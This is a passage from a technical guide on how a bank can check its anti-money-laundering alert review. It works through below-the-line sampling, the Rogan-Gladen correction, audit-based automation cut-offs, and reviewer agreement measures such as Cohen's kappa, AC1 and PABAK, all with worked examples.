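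Even this sample does not show whether the bank should open every case in the 1 to 5% group. Finding 15 cases in 1,000 is compatible with a prevalence from 0.8% to 2.5%, a range that includes the break-even point of 1.74%. The bank would do better to sample more heavily between 2% and 5%, where the decision is closest.

At 20 minutes each, 3,300 reviews take 1,100 hours, more than the bank spends on all its alerts in a month. Spread over a year, they take about 92 hours a month. A bank of this size could manage that, but some of the evidence will be nearly a year old by the end.

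### Reviewers who see suspicion where there is none

Reviewer mistakes make the estimate of missed cases much less accurate. The invented bank's reviewers wrongly escalate 5% of innocent cases. In a random sample of 300 unflagged cases, nearly all of them innocent, they will wrongly escalate about 15. Scaling that up to all 97,000 unflagged cases would give an estimate of close to 5,000 missed cases, when the true number is 150.

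In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 80%, the reviewers escalate on average 5.116% of the unflagged cases. The formula gives (0.05116 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75, or 0.155%, which corresponds to the correct count of 150 cases. In a real sample of 300, however, the number of escalations could easily vary between 11 and 19 by chance. If the reviewers escalate 12, the corrected rate is negative, and if they escalate 19, it is 1.8%, or about 1,700 missed cases. The bank also has to know the specificity precisely, because an error of half a percentage point moves the estimate by roughly 650 cases.

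The correction is more useful when reportable cases are common. At U.S. Bank, about half the tested items led to a SAR, too many for reviewer error alone to explain. If its investigators had made errors at the same rates as the invented bank's reviewers, the corrected rate would have been 60%. If they had wrongly escalated 20% of innocent cases and caught 90% of reportable ones, it would still have been 43%.

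For rare cases, a second review works better than a formula. In the sample of 3,300, first reviewers would escalate about 177 cases, of which 13 are reportable. A senior investigator who reads all 177 with the full facts can remove the 164 false alarms. If that investigator makes no mistakes, the Rogan-Gladen formula reduces to dividing the confirmed cases by the first reviewers' sensitivity, which gives 13 ÷ 0.8, or about 16 reportable cases in the sample.

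This still depends on a good figure for sensitivity. A bank that lacks one can have two people review every sampled case separately and send the investigator anything that either of them escalates. If their mistakes are independent, the pair will catch 96% of reportable cases, but the investigator's workload will grow to about 336 files. Assuming independence is optimistic, since both reviewers may miss a well-disguised case.

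A second reviewer who only checks the cases the first one escalated helps less. If each reviewer independently escalates 5% of innocent cases by mistake, both will escalate about eight innocent cases in the sample. They will both escalate only about ten reportable cases, so nearly half of the cases confirmed by the second reviewer would be false alarms.

### Selective and late labels

The below-the-line sample matters for the model as well as for the cut-off. A bank normally knows the outcome only for cases that its system selected for review. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, and *Laundromats*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, describes it at Dutch banks. If the bank looks only at alerts, the invented model seems perfect because it flagged all 350 known reportable cases. If the developers then retrain it with every unflagged case labelled innocent, they train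 it to treat the 150 reportable cases it missed as innocent too.

Random sampling avoids this problem because the bank knows each case's chance of being picked. In the stratified sample, a case scoring 1 to 5% represents 7 cases and a case scoring under 1% represents about 39. The developers can use the same weights in retraining. The estimate cannot include cases that reach investigators through tips from branch staff, though they may be more interesting, because nobody knows what share of similar cases they represent.

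Labels also arrive late. A bank may learn of a card fraud only when the customer disputes the charge. Deposits that look harmless in March can turn out in September to be part of a money-laundering pattern. If the bank counts undecided cases as innocent, its most recent months will look better than they were. The bank should leave each case out of the calculation until the review is finished, and for some types of activity it should review the case again after a fixed period.

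### What old audits can prove about today

Labels become more reliable if the bank waits longer for them, but by then customers and criminals may have changed their habits. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, offers a procedure for handling this trade-off in payment fraud, where software can approve a transaction, block it or send it to a person. By default, a person reviews every transaction, and software may approve low-scoring ones without review only while audits support it.

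The bank picks transactions for audit at random, including ones that the software would otherwise approve unseen. For each possible cut-off, the procedure then calculates an upper limit on the share of fraud among the approved transactions. When the audits find no fraud, the limit has the same form as the zero-finds bound above, though with a stricter confidence level because the procedure tests many cut-offs. It adds an allowance for the age of the evidence, and the cut-off passes if

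upper limit from audits + (largest expected rise in risk per period × average age of the audits) ≤ permitted fraud rate

The software uses the highest cut-off that passes the test, and people decide the remaining cases. In one of Deng's examples, 85 frauds had been found in 6,643 audits of online payments, which were on average 15 days old. The upper limit on the fraud rate was 1.906%, below the permitted 2%. Assuming nothing had changed since the audits, the software could therefore approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. People had to decide the other 490 and audit 308 of the approved ones. The actual fraud rate among the approved payments was 1.48%.

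Deng proves that any procedure of this kind needs an assumption about change that comes from outside the data, such as a maximum rise in risk per month. Two banks could have identical transactions, scores and audit results up to today, even if none of the transactions the software is about to approve at the first bank are fraudulent and all of those at the second are. Any rule based on these records would make the same decision at both banks, so it could not guarantee a low fraud rate at both. More audits of past transactions would not help, because their results would also be identical.

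The example is extreme, and a bank can reasonably believe that its risk does not jump from zero to 100% overnight. But someone has to choose the figure and defend it. Deng tried to derive one from past audits, but the ranges were too wide to use, typically 8 to 16 times the permitted fraud rate.

If the invented bank pools a year of monthly samples and each takes a month to review, its evidence is on average 6.5 months old. If the share of unflagged cases that are reportable could rise by 0.01 percentage points a month (an invented figure), the bank has to add an allowance of about 63 cases to the upper end of its estimate, raising it from 335 to nearly 400.

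Deng tested the procedure on three public datasets. In the last column of the table, the risk may rise in each period by 2.5% of the permitted rate.

| Data | Decided by software, assuming no change | Reviewed by people, including audits | Decided by software, allowing for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 84.4% | 24.1% | 5.4% |
| Card payments | 67.4% | 46.0% | 5.4% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 81.3% | 43.1% | 59.5% |

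The first two columns add up to more than 100% because people also audit some of the cases that software decides. The rows are not comparable because a period is a day in the first dataset and an hour in the second, and the permitted fraud rates differ. Within each row, the amount of automation depends heavily on how much change is assumed. Assuming too little change is dangerous. In a separate simulation, Deng found that the procedure approved at most about 4% of unsafe cut-offs when its allowance for change was correct, but up to 99.96% when it ignored a change that was happening.

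More auditing did not always save work either. For online payments with a three-day delay, auditing 5% of transactions left people with 27% of the caseload. Auditing 10% reduced their share to 23%, because the extra evidence allowed more automation. Auditing 30% raised it to 38%, because the audits added more work than they saved.

Deng simulated all of these audits by taking datasets with known answers and revealing a random part of the answers after an artificial delay, so the audits contained no mistakes. If a bank's reviewers wrongly escalated 5% of innocent cases, its audits would record many of them as fraud, and few cut-offs would pass. The rarity of fraud is another difficulty. About 0.15% of transactions in the card data were fraudulent, the same share as among the invented bank's unflagged cases, and the share left to software ranged from about 33% to 96% depending on which transactions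 happened to be audited.

### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers use a version of the below-the-line test, sometimes under court order. They read a random sample of the documents that a keyword search or a model has discarded and calculate the share that are relevant, which is called the elusion rate.

In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), a dispute over drug prices, the two sides agreed to search by keyword but disagreed about whether to sample the documents the search didn't select. The defendants objected to the extra work, but the federal magistrate judge in Illinois ordered the sample because he considered it reasonable and proportionate. He set a 95% confidence level and a margin of two percentage points, which requires about 2,400 documents. A sample of that size will reveal a search that has failed badly, but it is much less informative when relevant documents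 are rare. Even if none of the 2,400 is relevant, there could still be about 1,250 relevant documents in every million discarded.

A model can also have a low elusion rate and still miss many reportable cases. The invented bank's rate is only 0.15%, but its model misses 30% of reportable cases. Estimating sensitivity requires multiplying the elusion rate by the number of discarded cases and comparing the result with the number of reportable cases the search found.

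The protocol in another Illinois case from 2018, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, avoided this mistake. If a party used a model to reduce the number of documents people had to read, an expert on the subject had to review a sample of 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 that they had marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that nobody had read, without knowing which group each document came from. The results gave an estimate of recall for the whole process. The protocol treated recall of 70 to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, though not as proof of one.

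A bank can copy this design, but it would be using last year's cases to judge this year's cut-off. In a lawsuit, the sample comes from the same fixed collection of documents that the court cares about. The most useful part to copy is the sample of files that people had read and rejected. The invented bank's reviewers and investigators wrongly close 70 of the 350 reportable cases that the model flags, which lowers the sensitivity of the whole process from 70% to 56%. Those 70 cases make up 2.7% of the 2,588 closed alerts, so a closed alert is nearly twice as likely to be a missed case as a file scoring between 1% and 5%.

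## Measuring reviewer agreement with Cohen's kappa

The most reliable way to test reviewers is to compare their decisions with answers settled by senior investigators, but this takes a lot of the investigators' time. A bank can start with a quicker test by giving two reviewers the same alerts and seeing how often they reach the same decision. If they often differ, a customer's outcome depends partly on who reviewed the alert. Frequent agreement is weaker evidence that reviewers are right, because two people can make the same mistake.

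### Why raw agreement flatters reviewers

The obvious measure is the percentage of alerts on which the two reviewers agree. It comes out high whenever both of them close nearly everything. The invented bank's first reviewers escalate about 10% of the alerts in the review band. Two people who escalated 10% by drawing lots, without opening a file, would agree on

0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.82

or 82% of the alerts.

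*Assessing Agreement Using Cohen's Kappa*, a statistics teaching page, describes a study in which a panel judged whether a set of caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of panel members agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of cases. If each member had called 80% of the operations appropriate, random answers would have matched in 68% of cases, more than the 60% for the pair that agreed least. The study did not report how often members chose "appropriate", so readers could not tell whether the ratings had any validity.

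### Cohen's formula

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (po − pe) ÷ (1 − pe)

The observed agreement, po, is the share of cases on which both reviewers made the same decision. The chance agreement, pe, is the share on which they would have matched if each had kept their own escalation rate but ignored what was in the files. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often.

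Suppose the invented bank gives reviewers A and B 200 borderline alerts that their colleagues had found hard to decide.

| | B escalates | B closes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A escalates | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| A closes | 25 | 120 | 145 |
| Total | 65 | 135 | 200 |

They agree on 160 of the 200 alerts, so po is 0.80. A escalates 27.5% of the alerts and B escalates 32.5%. By chance, both would escalate 0.275 × 0.325, or 8.9%, and both would close 0.725 × 0.675, or 48.9%. Adding the two unrounded figures gives a pe of 0.57875, or about 0.579. Then

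kappa = (0.80 − 0.57875) ÷ (1 − 0.57875) = 0.525

which rounds up to 0.53. In numbers of alerts, chance accounts for about 116 agreements. That leaves 84 alerts on which A and B could have done better than chance, and they managed it on 44.

The word "chance" can mislead, because trained reviewers rarely guess. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, objects that pe unrealistically describes raters who guess on every item, and concludes that kappa may understate agreement. She recommends reporting both kappa and raw agreement, but adds that raw agreement alone may be enough when raters are well trained and seldom guess. That exception is wrong for alert review, because two reviewers who each escalate 2% of alerts will agree on at least 96% even if they never escalate the same one. It is better to treat pe as a baseline for comparison than as an estimate of how many decisions were lucky.

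### Testing a pass mark of 0.60

Another 200 alerts would give a somewhat different kappa. The usual approximate standard error, with n as the number of cases, is

√(po × (1 − po) ÷ n) ÷ (1 − pe) = √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 200) ÷ 0.421 = 0.067

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of kappa, from 0.39 to 0.66.

If the bank has set a pass mark of 0.60, the study does not establish whether A and B meet it. Their kappa of 0.53 is below the mark, but the interval runs from 0.39 to above 0.60, so their true agreement could be on either side.

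With exactly the same proportions, a larger study would need about 620 alerts to bring the top of the interval down to 0.60. The bank can't count on the same proportions again, so it should plan for more. Bujang and Baharum (2017), in *Guidelines of the minimum sample size requirements for Cohen's Kappa*, calculated that a study of a yes-or-no decision needs 563 cases for an 80% chance of telling a kappa of 0.5 from one of 0.6, and 742 for a 90% chance. Their figures assume that raters choose each answer equally often, and they advise doubling them otherwise. Since A and B escalate only about 30% of the alerts, the bank would need roughly 1,100 for an 80% chance. Two reviewers spending 20 minutes each on every alert would take about 750 hours, three-quarters of the time the bank spends on all its alerts in a month.

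Larger differences take far fewer cases to detect. Distinguishing a kappa of 0.5 from 0.7 takes 133 cases, or 266 after doubling. McHugh gives an example with 222 cases and a kappa of 0.85, where the interval runs from 0.78 to 0.92, well above 0.60. A study of two or three hundred alerts can therefore distinguish good agreement from mediocre, but it can't reliably distinguish 0.53 from 0.60.

Before the study, the bank should decide whether the pass mark applies to kappa itself or to the lower end of its confidence interval. With 200 alerts and similar escalation rates, reviewers would need a kappa of about 0.71 for the whole interval to lie above 0.60.

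Kappa estimates can be even less precise in very small studies. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), three people coded articles, and each pair coded 40 of the same articles. One pair agreed on 75% of them and had a kappa of 0.47, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.73. That range runs from agreement barely better than chance to agreement that most researchers would accept.

### Running the study

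The order of the steps matters, because some mistakes at the start can't be corrected afterwards.

1. Write a decision guide. It should explain what evidence justifies an escalation and what justifies closing an alert, with borderline examples of both.
2. Choose the cases and record how. Use only one alert per customer, because several alerts about the same person are not independent tests.
3. Have both reviewers judge every case alone, without seeing the model's score or each other's decision.
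4. Calculate raw agreement, kappa and the interval before anyone discusses the cases or a senior investigator settles the disputed ones.
5. Read every disagreement and note its cause.
6. Revise the guide where it was silent or unclear, and retrain any reviewer who misread it.
7. Repeat the test on fresh cases.

Kappa applies only to alerts like those sampled, so the sampling record is needed to interpret it. The 200 alerts in the example were unusually hard, so their kappa is weak evidence of agreement in the ordinary queue. Escalations are rarer there, which by itself tends to lower kappa. A random sample from the review band would represent daily work better but contain fewer of the cases that expose faults in the guide.

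Outsiders must also be able to understand the record. The first items in QAREL, a checklist for judging studies of diagnostic agreement, cover whether the cases and the raters were representative. *The reliability of a quality appraisal tool for studies of diagnostic reliability* describes a test in which reviewers applied the checklist to 30 such studies. The reviewers' kappa on whether the cases were representative was only 0.27.

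Independent judgment is the step a bank is most likely to get wrong. Many quality checks ask a second person to confirm or overturn a decision already in the file. Sim and Wright (2005), in *The Kappa Statistic in Reliability Studies*, warn that kappa is unsuitable for such checks, because a rater who knows the earlier answer and has doubts may go along with it. A visible model score can have a similar effect. If both reviewers rely on the score, they will agree partly because each agrees with the model.

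The bank can also test whether reviewers agree with themselves by giving them some of the same alerts again, in a different order and after enough time to forget their first answers. Sim and Wright cite a usual gap of 2 to 14 days. A reviewer who closes an alert on Monday and escalates it two weeks later will disagree with colleagues even if the guide is clear. Skilled work can be inconsistent too. McHugh cites a study of bone-density scans in which consistency coefficients for repeated readings ranged from 0.15 to 0.90.

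### Reading the disagreements

Kappa doesn't show whether reviewers differ at random or because one is consistently stricter. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) analyzes an example of consistent strictness. A neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans read the records of 149 Winnipeg patients and graded each as certain, probable, possible or doubtful multiple sclerosis. They gave the same grade to only 64 patients. The Winnipeg neurologist graded 84 patients as certain, and the New Orleans neurologist graded 44 as certain. For 33 patients, the Winnipeg neurologist chose "certain" and the New Orleans neurologist chose "probable". Treating those two grades as one raises kappa from 0.21 to 0.33, so a shared definition of "certain" would have helped, but most of the disagreement would have remained.

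In the invented study, B alone escalated 25 alerts and A alone escalated 15. B may be more willing to escalate, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way. The difference in their escalation rates also limits how high kappa can go. Even if B had escalated every alert that A did, B would still have escalated ten more, and kappa could not have exceeded 0.88. Sim and Wright discuss a study in which one clinician found neck-joint stiffness in 3 of 60 people and another found it in 9. The highest possible kappa was 0.46, so the actual value of 0.28 is better than it first appears.

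The files are more informative than these totals. Suppose 18 of the 25 alerts that only B escalated involve runs of cash deposits just below $10,000, like the café owner's. A closed them because nothing suggested that the customer was avoiding the currency report, while B took the amounts as sufficient evidence. The guide needs a rule that the amounts alone are not enough. If B had followed that rule, the two would have agreed on 178 alerts and kappa would have been 0.71. The bank should not report that figure as an improvement, because it comes from the same cases that prompted the change. It needs to test the rule on new alerts.

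Written reasons often reveal a simpler cause, such as a reviewer who never opened the account history. Confidence ratings are not a good substitute for them. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland*, coders rated their own confidence, yet about 11 of the 15 disagreements were between coders who had both rated it 2 or higher. If the bank had a senior investigator read only the alerts reviewers marked as doubtful, it could miss most of the disputes.

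### Choosing a coefficient

Cohen's original kappa measures agreement between two reviewers who choose between unordered categories, or between just two options, such as closing and escalating. Other review arrangements require a different coefficient.

| Arrangement | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers, close or escalate | Cohen's kappa |
| Two reviewers, ordered grades such as close, monitor and escalate | Weighted kappa |
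| Three or more reviewers on every case | Fleiss's kappa |
| Some ratings missing | Krippendorff's alpha |

#### Weighted kappa

Many banks allow a reviewer to keep an account under watch without escalating it. If one reviewer closes an alert and the other escalates it, the disagreement is more serious than if one closes it and the other chooses to monitor, but ordinary kappa counts both the same. Cohen introduced a weighted version in 1968, according to Banerjee et al. (1999), in *Beyond kappa*. It gives each kind of disagreement a penalty:

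weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed ÷ average penalty expected by chance)

Suppose A and B grade another 100 alerts.

| | B closes | B monitors | B escalates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A closes | 50 | 8 | 2 | 60 |
| A monitors | 6 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| A escalates | 4 | 2 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 74 of 100 alerts, are one grade apart on 20 and two grades apart on 6. Given how often each reviewer used each grade, chance alone would put them one grade apart on 32 alerts and two grades apart on 24. Linear weights give a one-grade gap a penalty of 0.5 and a two-grade gap a penalty of 1. The average observed penalty is (20 × 0.5 + 6) ÷ 100, or 0.16, and the average penalty expected by chance is (32 × 0.5 + 24) ÷ 100, or 0.40. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − (0.16 ÷ 0.40), or 0.60.

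Quadratic weights square the gap between grades, so a disagreement of one grade has a penalty of only 0.25. Weighted kappa then rises to 0.66, compared with 0.54 for ordinary kappa on the same table. With a pass mark of 0.60, the reviewers fail without weights, just pass with linear weights and pass comfortably with quadratic ones. The bank must therefore choose the weights before it sees the results and report which it used. The choice of weights makes a similar difference with real ratings. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which evaluates software that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa for ratings of legal language of 0.64 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic ones.

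The standard weighting schemes may not reflect how serious each disagreement is for a bank. If monitoring does not lead to a report, a reviewer who monitors a reportable case has nearly missed it, so the penalty for a disagreement between "monitor" and "escalate" should be larger than for one between "close" and "monitor". Sim and Wright note that researchers can set each penalty separately. They also use weights to find the source of disagreement, by counting one kind of disagreement at a time as agreement and seeing how far kappa rises. In the invented table, merging "close" and "monitor" raises ordinary kappa from 0.54 to 0.63, while merging "monitor" and "escalate" raises it only to 0.58, so the guide's description of when to monitor an account instead of closing the alert probably needs attention first.

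#### Fleiss's kappa

Fleiss's kappa, from 1971, compares reviewers in pairs. If two of three reviewers escalate an alert and one closes it, one of the three pairs agrees, so the alert scores one-third. Observed agreement is the average score across all alerts. To estimate chance agreement, Fleiss's kappa pools all reviewers' decisions into a single escalation rate, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each reviewer's own rate.

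For example, three reviewers judge 100 alerts. All three close 70 and all three escalate 12. Only one reviewer escalates each of another 10, and two escalate each of the remaining 8. The observed agreement is (82 + 18 ÷ 3) ÷ 100, or 0.88. Of the 300 decisions, 62 are escalations, or 20.7%, so the chance agreement is 0.207² + 0.793², or 0.672. Fleiss's kappa is (0.88 − 0.672) ÷ (1 − 0.672), or 0.63.

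A single kappa for the whole team can obscure frequent disagreement between two reviewers. The three coders in *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.74, but the values for individual pairs were 0.47, 0.83 and 0.90. A bank should calculate kappa for each pair too, and allow for the small number of cases behind each value.

#### Krippendorff's alpha

Some ratings will be missing when reviewers are on leave or when a bank has only some of its alerts read by more than two people. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a textbook chapter on choosing among these measures, observes that the literature often overlooks missing ratings. Krippendorff's alpha can use whatever ratings exist, though it leaves out alerts with only one rating because there is no second rating to compare. Like weighted kappa, it compares observed disagreement with the disagreement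 expected by chance. It accepts any number of reviewers and either ordered or unordered grades.

Alpha can't correct for the reasons ratings are missing. If reviewers skip the alerts they find difficult, the remaining alerts will be easier and agreement will look higher than it is. The bank should assign alerts at random and record every alert a reviewer declines to judge.

### What counts as good agreement

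Landis and Koch published the best-known labels for kappa values, although McHugh credits them to Cohen. McHugh also proposed a stricter set. *A Test of Reliability*, a study of diagnoses by cranial physicians, uses McHugh's set to interpret its results.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh's stricter labels |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | No separate label |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | None to slight |
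| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Minimal |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Weak |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Moderate |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect | Strong, then almost perfect above 0.90 |

The stricter bands start a hundredth lower in most rows, so a kappa of exactly 0.60 already counts as moderate.

Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the multiple sclerosis example. They did not base the boundaries on the harm that disagreement causes. A and B's kappa of 0.53 is "moderate" on their scale and "weak" on the stricter one, and the interval from 0.39 to 0.66 covers three labels on either scale. The QAREL researchers accepted moderate agreement or better, so A and B would have passed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide to building AI agents, describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable and values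 above 0.8 as strong, so A and B would fail by that convention.

McHugh considers any kappa below 0.60 inadequate, partly because she believes that a reliability of 0.50 to 0.60 means 40 to 50% of the data are wrong. A kappa in that range does not imply that error rate. A and B disagree on 40 of 200 alerts, and because they can only close or escalate each alert, one of them must be wrong each time. At least 40 of their 400 decisions (10%) are therefore wrong. The true figure is higher if they sometimes make the same mistake, but kappa cannot show how much higher. A strict pass mark may still be sensible where a missed case does a lot of harm, but the bank should base it on that harm, not on a supposed error rate.

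*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures for language data, reports that researchers dispute fixed thresholds. One proposal from 2021 is to replace them with benchmarks based on replication, on the grounds that they are too rigid for complex or subjective tasks. A bank could adapt this by having two experienced investigators judge the same alerts under the same conditions as the first reviewers. If the investigators reached a kappa of only 0.65, a pass mark of 0.80 for first reviewers would be unrealistic, and the bank would do better to clarify the guide or give reviewers more information about each customer. If the investigators reached 0.85 and the first reviewers 0.53, the bank would have good reason to look at training first.

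## Judging reviewers when kappa is not enough

Two reviewers can agree on 95% of alerts and still have a kappa of only 0.26. Suppose C and D, another pair of reviewers at the invented bank, judge 200 alerts, few of which are reportable.

| | D escalates | D closes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C escalates | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| C closes | 5 | 188 | 193 |
| Total | 7 | 193 | 200 |

Two reviewers make the same decision on 190 of 200 alerts, or 95%. Each escalates only 3.5% of the alerts, and two people escalating at random at that rate would agree on about 93.2%, so there is little room to do better than chance. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.93245) ÷ (1 − 0.93245), or about 0.26.

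Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this problem in 1990, along with a second one, that reviewers who differ in strictness can get a higher kappa than reviewers who don't. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give an example with two pairs of raters, both of which agree on 60 of 100 cases. In the first pair, the raters answer "yes" to 60 and 70 cases, and kappa is 0.13. In the second, they answer "yes" to 60 and 30 cases, and kappa is 0.26, because this pair would agree less often by chance. A bank that ranked its pairs of reviewers by kappa would prefer the second pair, although its members differ far more on how often to escalate.

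### Whether the low kappa is a defect

Statisticians have proposed several replacements for kappa. The prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is twice the raw agreement minus one, which gives C and D 0.90. AC1, which Gwet (2008) set out in detail, has the same form as kappa but a different correction for chance:

AC1 = (po − g) ÷ (1 − g), where g = 2 × average escalation rate × (1 − average escalation rate)

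For C and D, g is 0.068 and AC1 is 0.95. Measured agreement on the same 200 alerts is therefore 0.26, 0.90 or 0.95, depending on the coefficient.

PABAK contains no information beyond raw agreement. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* illustrates the adjustment with a study in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Both answered "yes" for 52 of those eyes, and kappa was 0.18. When the paper rearranged the 53 agreements into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa rose to 0.77, almost exactly the PABAK. The adjusted figure therefore describes agreement on a hypothetical, balanced set of eyes.

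Xie (2013) calls kappa unreliable as a general measure, and some published results look odd. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0 for dependent personality disorder and an AC1 of 0.89. Those values are consistent with a sample of ten patients in which one rater diagnosed one patient and the other diagnosed none. A critic of kappa would point out that the raters agreed on nine of the ten patients, while a defender would reply that they never agreed that anyone had the disorder.

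Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, defend kappa. They find it counterintuitive to compare agreement with g, because g is the rate at which two independent raters would *disagree*. As a result, AC1 can be high when the raters' decisions are unrelated, or even when they overlap as little as possible. In their example, both raters answer "yes" to 90% of cases and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11. They also object to applying Landis and Koch's labels to AC1, because its values tend to be much higher than kappa's.

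The same test on C and D settles which coefficient to use for alert review. If each still escalated seven alerts but never the same one, they would agree on 93% of alerts. PABAK would be 0.86, AC1 0.92 and kappa −0.04. A bank pays reviewers to pick out the few alerts that matter, and of the three coefficients only kappa would reveal that these two had picked entirely different ones.

The critics still have a point, since a kappa of 0.26 alone does not show where the reviewers disagree. The estimate is also very imprecise, because only 12 of the 200 alerts were escalated by any reviewer. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval from below zero to about 0.7.

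### Reporting escalations and closures separately

de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, recommend two figures that are easier to interpret:

agreement on escalations = 2 × joint escalations ÷ (C's escalations + D's escalations)

agreement on closures = 2 × joint closures ÷ (C's closures + D's closures)

C and D agree on 4 ÷ 14, or 29%, of escalations and on 376 ÷ 386, or 97%, of closures. If C escalates an alert, there is a 29% chance that D would too. A and B, who judged 200 unusually hard alerts, had a much lower raw agreement of 80%, but agreed on 67% of escalations and 86% of closures. These figures show that C and D need to discuss what justifies an escalation.

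De Vet and colleagues go further and advise against kappa for everyday clinical questions. They compare it to judging a weighing scale by the size of its error relative to the differences in weight between the people weighed. A scale that is off by half a kilogram is adequate for adults, whose weights vary widely, but not for newborns. Kappa likewise measures reviewers' errors relative to the variety of the cases. A doctor who wants to know whether a colleague would make the same diagnosis needs an absolute measure. But de Vet and colleagues accept relative measures for testing whether raters can pick out the abnormal cases in a large population. Alert review is partly a task of that kind, so a bank should report kappa as well as positive and negative specific agreement, along with the full two-by-two table.

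### The same reviewers on different samples

Kappa also depends on which alerts the bank puts in the study. If two reviewers have the same sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) and make their mistakes independently, their expected kappa at prevalence p is

p(1 − p)(Se + Sp − 1)² ÷ (e(1 − e))

where e is the share of cases each escalates, p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp). The table applies this to two reviewers with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%.

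| Sample from the invented month | Prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on escalations | Agreement on closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts above the upper cut-off | 35% | 83% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 72% | 87% |
| All alerts | 11.7% | 88% | 0.49 | 0.84 | 56% | 93% |
| Review band | 7% | 89% | 0.40 | 0.86 | 46% | 94% |
| Unflagged cases scoring 1 to 5% | 1.5% | 90% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 20% | 95% |

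The reviewers are equally good in every row. Kappa falls because mistakes make up a growing share of their escalations, from about 10% in the first row to 80% in the last, and two people rarely make the same random mistake. In the last row, each reviewer escalates about 61 of 1,000 cases, and only 12 of those 61 are reportable.

Whether a pair meets a fixed pass mark therefore depends as much on the sample as on the reviewers. With a mark of 0.45, we would expect this pair to pass on all alerts and fail on the review band. With a mark of 0.60, they would be borderline at best, since that is about the highest kappa they can expect at any prevalence. The bank should compare pairs only when they have reviewed the same cases, and record the escalation rates next to every kappa.

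Other coefficients do not solve this. AC1 rises as reportable cases get rarer, so reviewers score highest where they are least useful. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) models annotators who each get 10% of labels wrong at random. By its formulas, kappa drops from 0.64 to 0.25 when the share of positive cases falls from 50% to 5%, while AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.76 and PABAK stays at 0.64. Agreement on escalations also depends on prevalence, as the table shows, but it has a direct meaning for the people who receive the escalations.

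The calculation assumes that reviewers have the same sensitivity and specificity at every score. *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement* (Uebersax, 1987) argued that criticisms of kappa based on prevalence rest on one specific model of how people decide, which makes their importance hard to judge. Reportable cases with high scores may well be more blatant than those with low scores. Reviewers would then catch a larger share of them, and the true gap between the first and last rows would be wider than calculated.

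One response is to choose a balanced set of cases, as the University at Buffalo's *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* suggests. That makes kappa higher and more stable, but kappa then no longer measures agreement on the ordinary queue. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that non-random samples bias the estimated agreement. Using a balanced set is much less of a problem when the correct answers are known, because the bank can then measure reviewers' accuracy separately on reportable and innocent cases.

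### Agreement without correctness

Suppose 200 alerts include 40 reportable ones, and in 12 of those the customer has supplied a forged invoice. C and D learned from the same trainer that an invoice is a sufficient explanation, so both close all 12. They judge every other alert correctly, so their kappa is 1, but each has a sensitivity of 70%. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* cautions that paired errors may not be independent, and shared training is an obvious possible cause.

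Kappa can also make a good reviewer look bad. If a reviewer with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98% is paired with a colleague who escalates 30% of reportable cases and 20% of non-reportable ones, their expected kappa on the alerts above the upper cut-off is about 0.10. Kappa measures agreement between the two, so it can't show which of them needs retraining.

To measure a reviewer's accuracy, the bank needs a reference set of cases whose correct answers experts have settled. The reviewer judges these cases without seeing the answers. If a reviewer escalates 80 of 100 reportable cases and 10 of 200 innocent ones, the estimated sensitivity is 80% (95% interval 71 to 87%) and the false-escalation rate is 5% (about 2 to 9%). The set can contain a much higher proportion of reportable cases than the queue, because sensitivity is calculated only from reportable cases and the false-escalation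 rate only from innocent ones. The bank then applies both rates to the real prevalence in the review band, where 55% of this reviewer's escalations would be reportable.

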